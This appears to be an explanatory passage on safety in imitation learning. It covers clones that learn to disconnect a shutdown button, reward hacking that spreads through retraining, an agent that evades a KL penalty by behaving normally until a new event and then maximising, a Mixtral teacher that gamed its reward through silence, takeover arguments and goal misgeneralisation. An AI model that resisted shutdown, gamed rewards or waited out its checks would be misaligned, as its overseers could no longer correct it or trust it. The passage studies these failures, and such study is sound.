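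Staying close to the data can be an advantage. Suppose a robot is scored by a sensor under the tray that counts cups as they arrive. A planner that maximises the count may find that tapping the tray raises it faster than carrying cups. A clone asked for the highest count in its data will carry cups, because the operator never tapped the tray.

The same contrast appears in image generation. A program that adjusts a picture until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a mess of fur and whiskers. A generative model given the caption "cat" draws an ordinary-looking cat, because its output also has to resemble its training pictures. In the clone's formula, β(a | s) similarly keeps the policy near what people normally do.

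Demonstrations also contain preferences that nobody thought to put in the score. If the operators never knocked over a vase, a clone is unlikely to do so, even if doing so wouldn't lower its score. A clone can also learn from recordings without trying dangerous actions itself.

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, an online essay, applies the argument to shutdown. A *corrigible* system does not resist being corrected or switched off. In the essay's example, one player in a game can press a button that shuts the other player down, and the other player can disconnect the button. Disconnecting it at once is the best strategy for a high score. But if even the successful players in the recordings rarely disconnected it, a Decision Transformer asked for a high score will rarely do so either, so a model can learn to play well without learning to resist shutdown.

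### When a rare action becomes the likely one

This protection depends on what the user asks for. A reply to *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* describes a button that may be pressed at any step and a user who requests a far higher score. For example, suppose the player earns one point per step, a connected button has a 5% chance of being pressed at each step, and players disconnected it at the start of 1% of recorded games.

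| Score requested, at least | Recordings that reach it | How often a perfect clone disconnects the button |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 99.7% |

All four requests lie within the data, and the clone makes no mistakes. It becomes likely to disconnect the button because almost nobody reaches 200 points without doing so. The same selection leads a clone to gamble when the user asks for a rare return.

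Designers can make a model favour its most likely action by lowering its *temperature*. At half the normal temperature, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. This cuts the 1.7% in the first row to 0.03%, but raises the 63% in the third row to 74%. Lowering the temperature therefore suppresses a rare action only if it is still rare after conditioning.

If no recorded player ever disconnected the button, the perfect clone never disconnects it when asked for a score that some recording reached. For a higher score, its formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A network that has learned what the button does might then infer that it has to disconnect the button to reach that score, so better generalisation would make the system less safe here. According to the essay, its result depends entirely on the training data and would probably not hold if shutting the player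 down took two actions in a row.

### Retraining on discovered tricks

Designers who want better results than the demonstrators achieved may retrain the clone on its own attempts. Karwowski and Douglas proved that, under their assumptions, repeated retraining approaches the best policy for the chosen score. That is reassuring if the score measures what the designers want, but if it comes from the sensor under the tray, the highest-scoring policy is to tap the sensor.

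How quickly the clone gets there depends on how the designers set the target. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 attempts score 10 or less by carrying cups, and one scores 30 by tapping the tray.

| What the designers ask for | Taps in the next round, for a perfect clone |
|---|---|
| A score of exactly 8 | 0% |
| A score in the top 5% of attempts | 0.2% |
| Attempts weighted by exp(score) | Over 99.99% |

With the fixed target, the clone doesn't pick up the trick, while with exponential weighting, a single example is enough to make it use the trick almost every time. With the top-5% target, the tap is one of 500 attempts that the clone imitates, so it is rare at first. But if the designers replace all 10,000 attempts in each round, the share of taps grows from 0.2% to 4%, then 80%, then 100%.

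People could notice the trick before it spreads. An inspector who watches 100 random attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a tap when the rate is 0.2%, and a 98% chance when it is 4%. Always keeping half of the data from the human operator does not stop the spread. The rates become 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%, because taps still displace everything else in the top 5%. Real networks don't fit their data exactly, so the change could be slower or more sudden than these rates suggest.

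### Why distance from a predictor can mislead

Exponential weighting has a close relative in the training of language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning to raise a score R, with a penalty for moving away from the original model β:

maximise E_π[R] − λ KL(π ‖ β).

The policy π that maximizes expected reward R, minus a KL penalty of weight λ for departing from the original model β, is π ∝ β exp(R/λ). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) describes training with this penalty as approximate Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, training collapses the model onto a narrow set of outputs.

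Conditioning on an outcome to which the model gives probability p also shifts the distribution over whole trajectories by a KL divergence of ln(1/p). For an outcome with a chance of 1 in 22,000, the shift is 10 nats. Asking for a rare outcome therefore moves the policy away from the data, much as optimisation does.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to a predictive model can be a poor safeguard even when the people the model predicts are completely trustworthy. Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the operator never pours water on the table, but the predictor gives this a 0.1% chance because it can't rule it out. The predictor is still an excellent model of the operator, with KL(operator ‖ predictor) of only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the predictor has zero KL divergence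 from it, but KL(policy ‖ operator) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the operator never does.

Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit such doubts. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that weights every computable model of the demonstrators, giving shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any model that fits the recordings.
2. Write a second model that behaves identically until some new event happens, and maximises the score from then on.
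3. The event isn't in the recordings, so both models fit them equally well.
4. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the predictor gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
5. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises the score therefore pays a one-off distance of roughly Δ bits.

If the extra code takes 100 bits, that is about 69 nats. Over 10,000 actions, it comes to only 0.007 nats per action, so a limit that looks strict at each step can allow a complete change of behaviour. As in the number-line example, several rules fit the same data, but here an optimiser searches for the one that scores highest.

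More demonstrations help very little. They can only make new events more complicated to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the other played a teacher that earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The team trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, but limited its total distance from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

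The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing too. The scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Short replies also left room for more replies, and so for more rewards. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which continued silence was easy to predict and used almost none of the allowance. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total allowance.

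A distance of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers behaved this way, so the trained teacher was probably further from the human data than from the original model of those data. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat version in 85%.

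The experiment shows that an optimiser can push a predictor into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, then stay there with little penalty. A plain clone has no optimiser searching for such patterns, so the result is a stronger objection to adding reinforcement learning than to imitation itself. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which is harmless. The theorem's argument also assumes that high-scoring behaviour is generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

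### Asking for help when models disagree

The same work describes an imitator that can decline to act. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
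|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal on the left | Left 90%, right 10% | Left 80%, right 20% | Left 80%, right 10%, ask 10% |
| New goal on the right | Left 100% | Right 100% | Ask 100% |

In the second row, both models fit the old recordings but predict different actions for the new request. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average them and move in one direction or the other, while the cautious imitator stops. Jung and colleagues' coverage check also identifies unfamiliar requests, but an engineer must decide what to do about them.

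The imitator's set of models includes a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as likely as it is. If the true model of the demonstrator has initial weight w and α is less than δw, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent kept close to this imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator.

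The imitator also asks for help less often over time. The sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities stays bounded however long it runs, but the requests may never stop. For example, the bound would allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, which means a 1% chance of asking at step 10,000, about 200 requests by then, and about 2,000 by step one million.

No one can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. The imitator also asks for help when it is uncertain about what the demonstrator would do, not about whether the goal is possible. If every model predicts that the operator would stretch the arm towards the distant shelf, the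 imitator will stretch the arm without asking.

### The case for imitation

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation without an added optimiser is comparatively safe. They consider whether an advanced system trained to imitate people could take control of humanity and cause its extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would allow extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

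They answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that a network might learn "achieve this goal optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that human actions are plainly not optimal, and that a model has to fit all of the data. A rule that imitates people in most situations and optimises in a few would be more complicated than one that imitates people throughout.

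Another argument is that because imitating people requires simulating their planning, the network must contain a planner that could pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter point out that people plan imperfectly, and that the network has to reproduce this imperfect planning. Also, a planning routine inside the network only produces a plan. Something else has to connect that plan to actions in the world, and the argument includes no reason why training would make that connection.

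A third possibility is a hidden planner that imitates people during training to protect its own goals, then acts on those goals later. During training, it would be useful only for approving the output of the part that imitates people. The researchers therefore expect training to replace the planner with something simpler, though they don't consider this argument conclusive.

Their argument is strongest for a system asked to do what people do. If a user asks for the actions of a superintelligence, a good imitator gives a person's idea of those actions, and no person knows a plan that would work. The outcome is less clear when the request names a result that no person has achieved, because the network then has to extrapolate and is no longer imitating anyone in particular. The argument also concerns extinction and doesn't rule out smaller accidents, such as a robot dropping a full kettle after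 an unfamiliar request.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when it remains competent in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. For example, a robot might carry a kettle neatly to the wrong person, whereas dropping the kettle would be a failure of competence. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where Langosco, Shah and others studied agents whose training rewards fitted more than one goal.

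Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how orderly such unintended goals are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others had a second goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, making 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

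Nothing in training said which object to choose, so the agents could have wandered or chosen inconsistently. To check, the researchers gave every object a score for each agent, using

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second.

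The model fitted to these results shows how an old goal can outlast a new one. In a simplified version, an object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 4.

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

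In the second stage, the black cross needs only two more points to be worth 4, and one of them goes to the cross shape, which the red cross also has. The agent now does well on its latest task, so testing it only on the black cross would reveal no problem. Given both objects, however, the agent would choose the red cross 73% of the time.

In the full model, features differ in how quickly they gain value, and training on one can affect another. With 57 shared settings, the model predicted the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, better than the alternatives tested. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The agents all used the same type of network and learned by reinforcement learning in mazes, and each was trained only once. The figures may therefore not carry over to robots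 trained on demonstrations.

The robots that repeated a familiar task after the instruction changed were often competent in the same sense. That doesn't prove they had goals, since a lookup policy can produce the same behaviour. Moving the object is a better test because an agent with a goal should adjust, as π0.5 did when it followed the wrong object to its new position.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Better motor control or a more accurate planner can help a robot that carries out an unfamiliar request badly. But if the robot has picked the wrong goal, the same improvements help it reach the wrong goal in more situations.
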